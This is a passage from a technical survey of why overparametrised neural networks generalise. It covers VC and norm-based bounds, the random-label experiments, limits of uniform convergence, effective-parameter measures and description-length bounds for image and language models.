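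Lee and Cherkassky also argue that critics of VC theory use the wrong bound. They say that when V/n is 0.1, a bound of order √(V/n) gives an excess error of about 33%, while their bound, of order V/n, gives about 10%. These figures leave out the logarithm and the constants. With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, their formula gives 99% at V/n = 0.1, even without the confidence term. They are right that the V/n rate is better for small V, but with 800 examples it helps only if V is well below 80.

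The choice of constants matters less than the estimate of V. If V were 3.3, even the proven constants would give a respectable bound of 13.5%. The formula rises with V for any of these constants, so the bound always peaks where the estimate of V is highest. The agreement between the curves is therefore more evidence that ‖w‖ tracks test error, which practitioners already knew, than evidence for the bound itself.

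### A network with a trained hidden layer

Lee and Cherkassky also trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the same images by gradient descent, for 6,000 passes through the data. They estimated V as the squared norm of the output weights alone. With 2,000 hidden units, the estimate was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%, compared with 3.3 and 3.7% for the fixed random features. They found a similar pattern in networks with two hidden layers and in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

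This estimate is a hypothesis, proposed only for wide networks and well-separated classes. It rests on the finding that very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training. But no theorem bounds V by the output norm when the hidden layer can also change. Suppose we adjust the incoming weights so that every hidden unit's output is ten times larger, then divide all outgoing weights by ten. The network computes the same function, but the squared output norm falls from 2.3 to 0.023. With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and without the confidence term, the formula then gives 0.1% instead of 5.9%. A sound measure therefore has to include the weights on both sides of each hidden unit.

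### Distance from the starting weights

The path norm is the sum of products that Yang and Zhou limited to obtain their optimal rate. Each product combines the sizes of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the norm unchanged.

In very wide networks, the path norm may be large before training because it adds up the random starting weights of so many units. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore replace each incoming weight vector with its change during training. This modified path norm starts at zero and stays small if training moves the hidden weights only a little. Their bound has a separate term for the network's initial random features.

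They tested the bound on two-layer ReLU networks that distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and up to 262,144 hidden units. The largest network had about 268 million incoming weights, or more than 20,000 per image. With the usual form of the random initialisation they used, its ordinary path norm would start at about 800. At that norm, the bound would be nearly 2,900%. With this many images, it falls below 100% only for path norms under about 26.

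Lei and Xie report that their bound stayed below 100% at every width, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. None of the earlier bounds they evaluated did. The theorem holds for all weights at once, so one can measure the norm after training. It assumes independent examples, starting weights that do not depend on the data, and an activation function with bounded slope, such as ReLU or sigmoid.

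An error bound below 100% is a low standard for a task with two classes, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. The result still matters because it is a non-vacuous guarantee for a heavily overparametrised network, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Bounds for deeper networks

For deeper networks, most weight-size bounds multiply the norms of all the weight matrices. One well-known bound uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, show how quickly this product can grow. If every matrix has rank 10, meaning that its outputs vary in only ten independent directions, and neither stretches nor shrinks inputs along those directions, then each squared Frobenius norm is 10. With ten layers, the bound requires on the order of 10¹⁰ examples.

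Later bounds replace most of these factors with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In the example this norm is 1, so the product no longer grows with depth, but other terms still depend on the width or on how far the weights have moved. Ledent and colleagues describe these bounds as largely vacuous, by large margins. Course slides from the University of British Columbia illustrate such results with a proof that an error rate is "less than 17", or 1,700%.

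Ledent and colleagues use another regularity of trained networks. Gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank, especially in deep networks. Their bound can treat each layer as a low-rank matrix, as a matrix with small norm, or as something in between, whichever works best. If the ranks are low, the number of examples required is of order

width × rank × (number of layers)²,

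up to logarithmic factors.

For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is about a million examples, compared with about 100 million for bounds that count all the weights. The network has about ten million weights, so it could be overparametrised and still have a guarantee. But a million is only the order of magnitude, before constants and logarithms, and is already 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The improvement also depends on training finding low-rank weights, because the bound is no better than counting weights if the rank is close to the width.

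## The argument from random labels against VC explanations

The best-known argument against VC explanations of deep learning comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. The argument has four steps:

1. Standard networks can fit random labels perfectly.
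2. Their VC dimension V is therefore at least of the order of n, the number of training examples.
3. The VC bound on their generalisation gap is therefore vacuous.
4. VC theory therefore cannot explain why these networks generalise.

The first three claims hold for the networks in the experiment. The fourth does not follow from them, because the theory can also be applied to a smaller class than all the functions the network can compute. Much of the later debate is about whether any smaller class would work.

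### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label from the ten classes. They kept the networks, the training method and its settings the same. The table shows their results without explicit regularisation, such as penalties on large weights. The last two networks are fully connected, with 512 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
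|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels was slower by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also learn labels for images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still reached zero training error, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

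Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that their weights align with the main directions in which the images vary, which can help when the networks are later trained on new images.

### From one random labelling to a large VC dimension

Fitting one random labelling of the images is strong evidence that V is large, though it does not prove that the network shatters them, because shattering requires all 2ⁿ labellings. Merging the ten image classes into two groups of five gives each image a random label of +1 or −1, so the two-label theory applies. A function class that can produce only 4% of all labellings has a 4% chance of fitting a random one. By Sauer's lemma, a function class with V of 24,800 or less can produce less than 4% of the labellings of 50,000 images, so a perfect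 fit suggests that V is at least about half the number of images.

The lemma does not support a much stronger conclusion. For 50,000 points, the class of all labellings with at most 25,000 positive labels contains just over half of all possible labellings. It therefore fits a random labelling more than half the time, but its VC dimension is only 25,000.

A similar counting argument works when the fit is imperfect. A class with a small V can produce only a few labellings, and each is within 0.66% of only a limited number of others. This implies that V is at least about 18,000 for the network that got 99.34% of the random labels right, and at least about a fifth of the number of images for the ImageNet result.

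For the network with one hidden layer, we can prove more without any experiment. It takes 2,352 pixel values as input and has 512 ReLU units. Three ReLU units can form a narrow ridge along a hyperplane, with output 1 on the hyperplane and 0 a short distance away. If the inputs are in general position, a hyperplane can pass through any 2,352 of them and miss all the others. The network has enough units for 170 ridges, which can cover 399,840 inputs. To produce any labelling, it covers the inputs with the rarer label and gives all other inputs the opposite label. With a single output, this network therefore shatters sets of 799,680 inputs, 16 times the number of training images. (Eric Baum used the same idea for threshold units in 1988.)

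### From a large VC dimension to a failed guarantee

When V is at least n/2, the VC bound is vacuous. However, a large V only proves that uniform convergence fails for some source of data, and uniform convergence may still hold for the source being studied. Suppose the inputs can take only 100 different values. Even a network with infinite V can then label them in at most 2¹⁰⁰ ways. With a million examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between training and test error to 0.6% for every function the network can compute, at 95% confidence.

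The random-label experiment itself shows that photographs are not such an easy source. About 5,000 of the 50,000 random labels must have been correct by chance, and the images with those labels are a random sample of correctly labelled photographs. The Inception network fitted all of them, yet its true error was about 90%. Its function class therefore contains a function with a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points for a training set of 5,000 correctly labelled photographs. With two labels instead of ten, about 25,000 random labels would be correct, and the gap would be about 50 points.

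Uniform convergence over all the functions the network can compute therefore fails on these photographs, at least for training sets of these sizes. This is a stronger result than showing that V is large. Zhang and colleagues express the same idea in terms of Rademacher complexity.

### Classes restricted by architecture or training

A vacuous bound for one class does not rule out a useful bound for a smaller class that still contains the trained network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that their reasoning applies to the VC dimension "unless we further restrict the network".

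Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the experiment also rules out a VC explanation that counts only the functions training can reach. Their reason is that ordinary training did reach functions that fit random labels. They call the size of this restricted set the effective capacity, as opposed to the nominal capacity of the architecture.

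That conclusion is right for the set of all functions that training can reach from any labels. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that this set includes functions that training finds only on data that would almost never occur. A source of correctly labelled photographs will practically never produce 50,000 random labels. The experiment therefore does not measure the size of the smaller class of functions that training finds on typical samples of real data.

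Another option is to restrict the size of the weights, which can keep a margin-based version of V small. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With it, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet did not. Explicit regularisation was also not essential for good predictions, since Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05% with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. These results weigh against explaining generalisation by explicit penalties, but gradient descent may keep the weights small without a penalty. In linear models whose weights start at zero, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

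### HANNs cannot fit random labels

The first claim in the argument is false for some overparametrised networks. With a million examples, the HANN with 62 lines in the plane has about 290 trillion weights per example, but fewer than 5,700 bits are enough to specify any labelling it can produce on those examples.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a fixed labelling disagrees with random labels on less than 50% − t of the examples is at most exp(−2nt²). For t = 4.45%, summing this bound over 2⁵⁷⁰⁰ labellings gives less than one in 10,000. The HANN's training error on random labels is therefore almost certain to be above 45%, however well we train it. Baldi and Vershynin's sharper count for the lines raises this limit to 46%. If the lines divide the examples evenly among the 1,954 cells, labelling each cell by majority gives an error of about 48%, so the minimum error can't be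 much above the limit.

Any network with a useful VC guarantee must fit random labels poorly. When labels are coin tosses, every classifier has a true error of 50%. A guarantee that covers every source of data and keeps training error within 10 percentage points of true error then implies a training error of at least 40%. Wang and Scott therefore show that a network can have far more weights than examples and still be unable to fit noise. They do not explain how the same network can fit random labels and also predict well after training on true ones, which is what puzzled Zhang and colleagues.

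The HANNs in Wang and Scott's experiments needed dropout to keep them from fitting the training data perfectly. In this respect they were closer to ordinary networks, but their VC bounds were vacuous.

### Uniform convergence over the functions that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples in which uniform convergence fails even when we keep only the functions that training finds on typical data. They allow us to discard a small share of the possible training sets and keep only the functions learned from the rest. No smaller class could give a guarantee for the training method.

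Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers whose variances add up to 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. This step sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

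The classifier is correct on an input when its output times the label is positive. The table shows what each part of the input contributes to this product for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | almost always right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

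The classifier has zero training error and a true error of about 0.004%. Reversing the noise in every training example gives another training set that is exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier misclassifies every example in it.

Discarding unlikely training sets does not avoid the problem. If the sets we keep have a total probability of at least 3/4, they must include some set and its reversed twin. The function learned from one has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the other. Any bound on the difference between true error and error on a training set that holds for all the remaining functions and training sets must therefore be close to 100%.

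A bound based on weight size fails here too. The length of the weight vector grows like 6√n, so more data does not help. The Rademacher bound from the previous section is about 190% for every n, even if we count outputs up to 36 as hesitant, which is about as large as they get on the training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs had 1,000 features and lay on two concentric spheres, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples, n, grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The resulting dataset was as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The learned boundary ran between the spheres almost everywhere but bent around the training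 points.

They also evaluated two published weight-size bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST. With one example per training step, the test error fell like n^(−0.43) as the number of training examples n increased, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Both bounds scaled better with n when each training step used more examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. In their examples, uniform convergence fails because some functions with low true error have high error on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long point out that a guarantee only has to rule out functions with low training error and high true error. The linear example has no such functions, because every function in the restricted class has low true error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing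 proof techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are in effect two-sided, and that they know of no easy way to change this. Their result therefore limits the usual methods of proof but leaves one-sided guarantees possible.

### Replacing the trained function with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond by applying uniform convergence to a different function. They choose a surrogate that resembles the trained function but depends less on the details of the training data. The trained function's generalisation gap is then the sum of three terms:

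1. the trained function's true error minus the surrogate's true error
2. the surrogate's own generalisation gap
3. the surrogate's training error minus the trained function's training error

Uniform convergence only has to control the surrogate's gap. The other two terms need separate arguments.

One of their examples uses strings of bits, with a label that depends on whether 0s or 1s are in the majority. The learned classifier is right except when the input is not in the training set but its exact opposite is. For 61-bit strings and 50,000 training examples, such errors are extremely rare. But the classifier gets every string wrong in the set of opposites, which is an equally likely sample. The class of all classifiers this method can learn also has a V of at least n, because for each of n strings we can choose whether to train on the string or its opposite. (Negrea and colleagues use strings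 of even length, but then the symmetry fails for strings with equally many 0s and 1s.)

The surrogate replaces the first 30 bits of every training string with new random bits each time it makes a prediction. It almost never makes the problematic errors, because random bits rarely reproduce the opposite of a training string. Uniform convergence for the surrogate then limits the trained classifier's expected gap to about 0.04%.

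For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use as their surrogate the fit that training would have found if the labels contained no noise. Computing this fit requires knowing the noise, but the proof only needs the fit to exist. Uniform convergence applies to the surrogate, and a separate calculation shows that fitting the noise adds little error. The method preserves part of the classical explanation, but it requires a suitable surrogate, and they do not provide one for an ordinary deep network.

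### Uniform convergence over interpolators

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the trained function but compare it only with other functions that fit the training data perfectly. This removes Nagarajan and Kolter's difficulty, because a function that misclassifies the reversed training set is excluded when that set is the training data.

They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs, at least as many features as examples, and noise of variance σ² in the labels. With high probability, every interpolator whose weight vector has length at most B has an expected squared error of at most about

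B² · T / n,

where T is the average squared length of an input. A few directions in which the inputs vary strongly can be left out of T at little cost.

Suppose the true weight vector has length A. If the remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions, the shortest interpolator has length at most about A + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives

expected squared error ≤ about (σ + A√(T/n))².

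No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ². If we ignore the correction factors, the bound is 0.605 for σ² = A² = 0.5, T = 100 and n = 10,000, compared with a minimum of 0.5. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1. The bound approaches σ² if T/n tends to zero, even though the predictor fits all the noise.

The constant in front of B²T/n has to be 1 for this to work. With a constant of 2, the limit would be 2σ², and the theorem would not imply that the predictor approaches the optimum. Earlier bounds of this form held for more general data but had large constants and logarithmic factors.

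Label noise limits how small any bound on an interpolating classifier's generalization gap can be. If a tenth of the labels are random errors that no classifier can predict, an interpolating classifier has zero training error but a true error of at least 10%. A bound of 11% would still show that the classifier is nearly optimal, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that bounds on the gap are vacuous in such cases. Proving a bound that close to the noise level is difficult, though Koehler and colleagues did so for Gaussian regression.

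### What the trained function alone cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long prove a different negative result, which also applies to one-sided bounds. They consider bounds on excess error that depend only on the trained function, the number of examples n and the confidence level. The bounds must hold for a broad range of data sources and must not worsen quickly as n grows. For linear regression with the minimum-norm interpolator, they show that any such bound stays above a fixed constant for most sample sizes on some harmless-looking Gaussian sources, even though the actual excess error on those sources is at most of order 1/√n.

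The proof compares two data sources that look alike. One draws inputs from a continuous distribution, so no input repeats. The other draws inputs from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set. As in Kohler and Krzyżak's example, interpolating noisy labels is harmful on the finite list, where new inputs often repeat training inputs. It does little harm in the continuous case.

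The shortest interpolator treats repeated inputs as one input with the average label. Bartlett and Long can therefore adjust the noise in the continuous case so that both sources produce trained functions with the same distribution. A bound that is valid for the finite list must be large, so it is also large for the continuous source, even though the predictor is good there.

Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict their theorem. Bartlett and Long's bounds cannot use the training error or the noise level, and they limit excess error rather than the generalisation gap. Koehler and colleagues' theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list. Together, the two results show that a good guarantee for interpolating noisy data needs some information about the source of the data.

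### Recent bounds for trained networks

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, assume that a small network could classify the data perfectly. They study two-layer networks with all weights between −1 and 1. Suppose some network of width u gives every possible input the right label with an output of at least c in magnitude. If a wider network of width w minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on n examples with d features, its true error for ReLU units is at most of order

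u/(cw) + d(u + c)√(log 4d)/(c√n) + √(log(2/δ)/n).

Extra width makes this bound smaller. A wide network can contain w/u copies of the small network, so it can give the right answers with outputs w/u times as large. The wide network's ability to fit noise also grows in proportion to w, and the two effects cancel in the second term. Random labels do not contradict the theorem, because no small network can predict them.

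The bound is weak for images. With 784 pixels, u = 10 and c = 1, the second term stays above 100% until there are about 600 million examples, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires a minimum distance between the classes, which excludes noisy labels. In practice, u and c are unknown. Yu and colleagues prove that some dependence on u is unavoidable, because for some sources that require a network of width u, training on fewer than about u examples leads to poor generalisation.

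Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the geometry of the data instead in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*. They match each test example with the nearest training example, where the distance includes the difference in labels and the difference in inputs after the first weight matrix is applied. For a network with zero training error, the average squared distance, multiplied by a constant that depends on the later layers, bounds the squared test error. This result requires no assumption about probabilities.

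When there are no more training examples than input features, a ReLU network of any depth and width can be built with zero training error and a constant of 1. The first layer makes a linear fit and the later layers pass its outputs on. MNIST images have 784 input features, so this construction covers at most 784 of the 60,000 training images. In the reported experiments, the bound was within 22% of the true test error on average. But calculating it requires labelled test examples, which could be used to measure the test error directly. The result therefore relates error to distance in the data, but it can't guarantee a network's accuracy in advance.

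Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own bound. For fully connected networks, the gap is at most of order

√( (1/n) · Σ (input width + output width) · (effective dimension) ),

where the sum runs over the layers, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension of a layer is a smoothed count of the directions in which its inputs vary across the data. A network that fits random labels must have a large value of this bound, since its gap really is large, but a network trained on true labels may have a small one.

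For ten layers of width 1,000, each with an effective dimension of 10, the sum is 200,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound then requires more than 200,000 examples, compared with about a million for the low-rank bound of Ledent and colleagues. In Li and Xu's experiments, their complexity measure fell as networks became more overparametrised. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero.

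Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many recent explanations are based on the simplicity of individual trained networks, without a theorem that connects this simplicity to generalisation. Li and Xu prove such a theorem, but its unconditional form depends on how the network's features vary over the whole population, which nobody can observe. They can calculate the bound from training data alone only if the directions of variation in the sample match those in the population closely enough. Whether ordinary properties of the features guarantee this match is an open problem.

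## Whether the number of parameters explains generalisation

Explanations of generalisation that don't use the VC dimension often rely on the number of weights, p. There are three separate claims about p. The first, that p limits the generalisation gap, holds only when there is far more data than weights. The second, that p predicts test error when we compare networks of the same kind, holds for some families of networks under fixed training conditions. The evidence is mostly against the third, that p measures the complexity of the function a trained network computes.

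### The gap between training and true error

With 16-bit weights, a network can compute at most 2^(16p) functions, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far true error can exceed training error. At 95% confidence, this limit falls below 100% at about 5.5 examples per weight and below 10% at about 550. A small network with plenty of data therefore has a real guarantee based on p. (The sine classifier has none, because its single weight has unlimited precision.)

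The actual gap between training and test accuracy can be very different from the VC-dimension limit. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the number of parameters, p, and the number of training examples, n, were the same. No formula that uses only p and n can be close to both gaps.

### Test error as networks grow

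Within a family of networks, those with more weights often have lower test error. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports this for fully connected networks trained on about 10,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% with 6,514 weights to 95.4% with 27,562, where training accuracy was 100%, and to 96.9% with about 930,000. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, test error instead peaked near the size at which they began to fit the training data, then fell as the networks grew larger.

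The relation between the number of parameters and generalisation also depends on how the networks are trained. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes networks with one hidden layer, trained on a subset of MNIST. Test error fell in its second descent at widths between 50 and 1,000, but networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units had very large test errors despite fitting the training data perfectly. Retraining them with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes through the data lowered their test error without changing the number of weights.

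For language models, the number of parameters predicts performance poorly unless the amount of training data is also known. *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts a 2022 comparison in which Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, with 280 billion. Training took about the same amount of computation for both, but Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Gopher on about 300 billion. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent, and suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

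### Effective parameters

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent looks strange partly because the usual graphs have the wrong quantity on the horizontal axis. They replace p with an effective number of parameters, which they calculate from how a trained model uses its training labels. Many models predict with a weighted sum of those labels,

s₁(x)·y₁ + s₂(x)·y₂ + … + sₙ(x)·yₙ,

where the weights sᵢ(x) depend on the input x. Statisticians call such models smoothers. If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ² and we treat the sᵢ as fixed, the noise in the prediction has variance σ² times the sum of the squared sᵢ. In ordinary linear regression with p features and p < n, this sum averages p/n over the training inputs. Curth and colleagues therefore define

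effective parameters = n × (average over the chosen inputs of the sum of the squared sᵢ).

This gives p for ordinary regression on the training inputs, but one can also evaluate it on new inputs.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a decision tree so deep that each leaf contains one of them. The tree predicts by copying a single label, so the sum of the squared weights is 1 and the effective number is 10,000. Now average ten such trees that copy ten different labels for a new input. Each label has weight 1/10, so the sum is 1/10 and the effective number is 1,000, although the number of leaves has risen to 100,000. On a training input, every tree copies that input's label, so the effective number is still 10,000.

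Curth and colleagues used this measure to reanalyse the experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression in Belkin's 2019 paper on double descent. Each experiment had added parameters in two different ways, one after the other:

| Model | First way of adding parameters | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | more leaves in a single tree | more trees to average |
| Boosting | more rounds of correction | more boosted models to average |
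| Linear regression | more features, up to the number of examples | further features, with the smallest weights that fit |

In linear regression the change is hard to see, because both stages add features. Once there are more than n features, the smallest-weight solution gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. The method constructs these combinations without using the labels. Further features can improve the combinations, but the number of coefficients fitted to the labels stays at n.

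The original double descent experiments added parameters in two ways, one after the other. When Curth and colleagues varied one and held the other fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off. The second descent began exactly where the original experiments switched from one way to the other. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it, and by switching several times they could create several peaks. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on test inputs, the double descent curves took the classical U shape.

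This is good evidence against using p to measure complexity, but it doesn't fully explain test error. One can calculate the effective number only after training, and no theorem in the paper bounds test error by it. For trees, the sᵢ also depend on the labels, so the variance argument is only approximate.

### Effective parameters in neural networks

The 2023 paper's measure did not cover deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extended it to them with an approximation. If a training step is small, the change in each prediction is nearly linear in the change in the weights. With squared loss, the step also depends linearly on the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Adding up the steps gives the final prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that depends on the starting weights.

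In one experiment, ReLU networks with one hidden layer were trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, the effective number of parameters on training inputs kept rising. On test inputs, both the effective number and the error fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The effective number also changed during the training of a single network, although the actual number of parameters, p, stayed the same. In some cases, test error kept improving long after training error had reached its minimum, and the gap between the effective numbers on training and test inputs widened during this period.

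In a test with a three-layer network, the approximation was accurate for small learning rates. It requires the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues say is probably too computationally demanding for extremely large networks. They have not tested the extension on anything like a current language model.

Other definitions of complexity can give different answers. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip some training labels, refit the network and measure how much its outputs for those examples change. They compare this measure with an estimate from cross-validation, using small networks such as one with 26 weights trained on 200 examples. The two are close only when the fitted model describes the source of the data well.

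Wilson uses another measure, effective dimensionality, which is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, for a fixed constant α. It roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Wilson says that effective dimensionality falls during the second descent, even in linear models, while Curth and colleagues say that it does not fall in linear regression. Curth and colleagues are right for squared error with unscaled features, because adding a feature cannot lower the non-zero eigenvalues. The sum therefore cannot fall unless one also rescales the features or changes α.

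### A bound from the length of a description

We can derive a guarantee from a trained function's complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to describe it. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that gives each function its own string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the results begin with a given string of b bits with probability 2^(−b). They cannot begin with two different strings from the code, so the probabilities for all the strings in the code add up to at most 1.

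Now divide the allowed failure probability δ among the functions, giving a share of δ·2^(−b) to each function with a b-bit description. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a function's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the function's share and solving for ε gives

true error ≤ training error + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

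The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all functions at once, including the one found by training. More generally, we can give each function h any prior probability P(h), as long as these probabilities add up to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) replaces b·ln 2.

A network may have a much shorter description than a list of all its weights. Suppose a random seed, fixed in advance, determines the starting weights and 500 random directions in weight space. Training then finds only how far to move in each direction. If we round these 500 distances to four bits each, the description has 2,000 bits whether the network has a million weights or a billion. With 50,000 examples, the gap between training error and expected error on new data is at most 12 percentage points at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, but a network restricted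 to 500 directions may be unable to reach a low training error.

| Length of description | Limit on the gap for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8% |
| 10,000 bits | 26% |
| 100,000 bits | 83% |
| 31.5 million bits (Jordan's 1.97 million weights at 16 bits each) | 1,480% |

The limit falls below 100% when the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), which is about 0.07 bits per weight for Jordan's network.

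PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter still when many functions would do equally well. If the acceptable functions have a total prior probability of q, and we draw one of them at random in proportion to its prior probability, the bound contains ln(1/q) instead of the larger ln(1/P(h)) for the particular function h drawn. The ln(1/q) term measures only the information needed to narrow the choice down to the acceptable set.

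### A certificate for an image classifier

In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used description lengths to bound the error of image networks. Bazinet and colleagues explain that Lotfi's group trained within a small subspace of the weights, rounded the resulting numbers and used a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. Wilson highlights the group's result that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has a true error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

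Lotfi and colleagues got a figure this low by choosing the prior using part of the training images and calculating the bound on the rest. The network can do much of its learning from the images used for the prior, so the low figure does not show that everything it learned fits in a short description. Bazinet and colleagues' certificate from held-out images, which used no compression, was almost as low at 17.4%.

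### Tokens per parameter

Large language models are often not overparametrised if every token counts as a training example. Gopher trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20, which has become a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The ratio varies widely among newer models. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from the same year, has about one trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter.

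However, tokens in the same document are not independent examples. If documents average 1,000 tokens and each counts as one example, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 50 parameters per example. Proofs that count tokens as examples have to allow for this dependence. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, do so with a martingale inequality, which compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Strictly, such a bound applies to new continuations of the training text, not to new documents.

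Finzi and colleagues found that larger models can have smaller guaranteed generalisation gaps even when the number of training tokens per parameter stays at 20. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, and their loss varies less from token to token. Since the ratio of parameters to data is the same for all these models, it cannot explain the improvement.

### The newest bound for language models

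Early bounds for language models came from compressing the weights. Lotfi and colleagues combined training in a random subspace with low-rank updates to the weight matrices, and Finzi and colleagues rounded each weight to four bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead. Their code works as follows:

1. A student model starts from agreed weights and uses a shared random seed to generate a numbered series of candidate batches of text.
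2. A teacher model, usually trained on real text, selects one candidate. The selection rule makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the number of the chosen candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process starts again.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the training and obtain the same student. If the teacher and student have similar distributions, an early candidate usually works, and its number takes few bits to record. On average, each step takes about KL bits, plus an overhead of at most 2·log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the teacher's distribution is from the student's. The total therefore depends on what the student still has to learn from the teacher, not on how many weights it has or how unpredictable the text is.

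For models with 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter. We can put this into the bound that Qiu and colleagues use. If C is the length of the description in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of tokens, the gap in the average loss is at most about

C·ln(vocabulary size) + (√2 + Σ)·√C,

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies. The table leaves out Σ and assumes GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and guessing all tokens with equal probability would give a loss of 10.8.

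| Bits per parameter | Limit on the gap, before adding the Σ term |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 |

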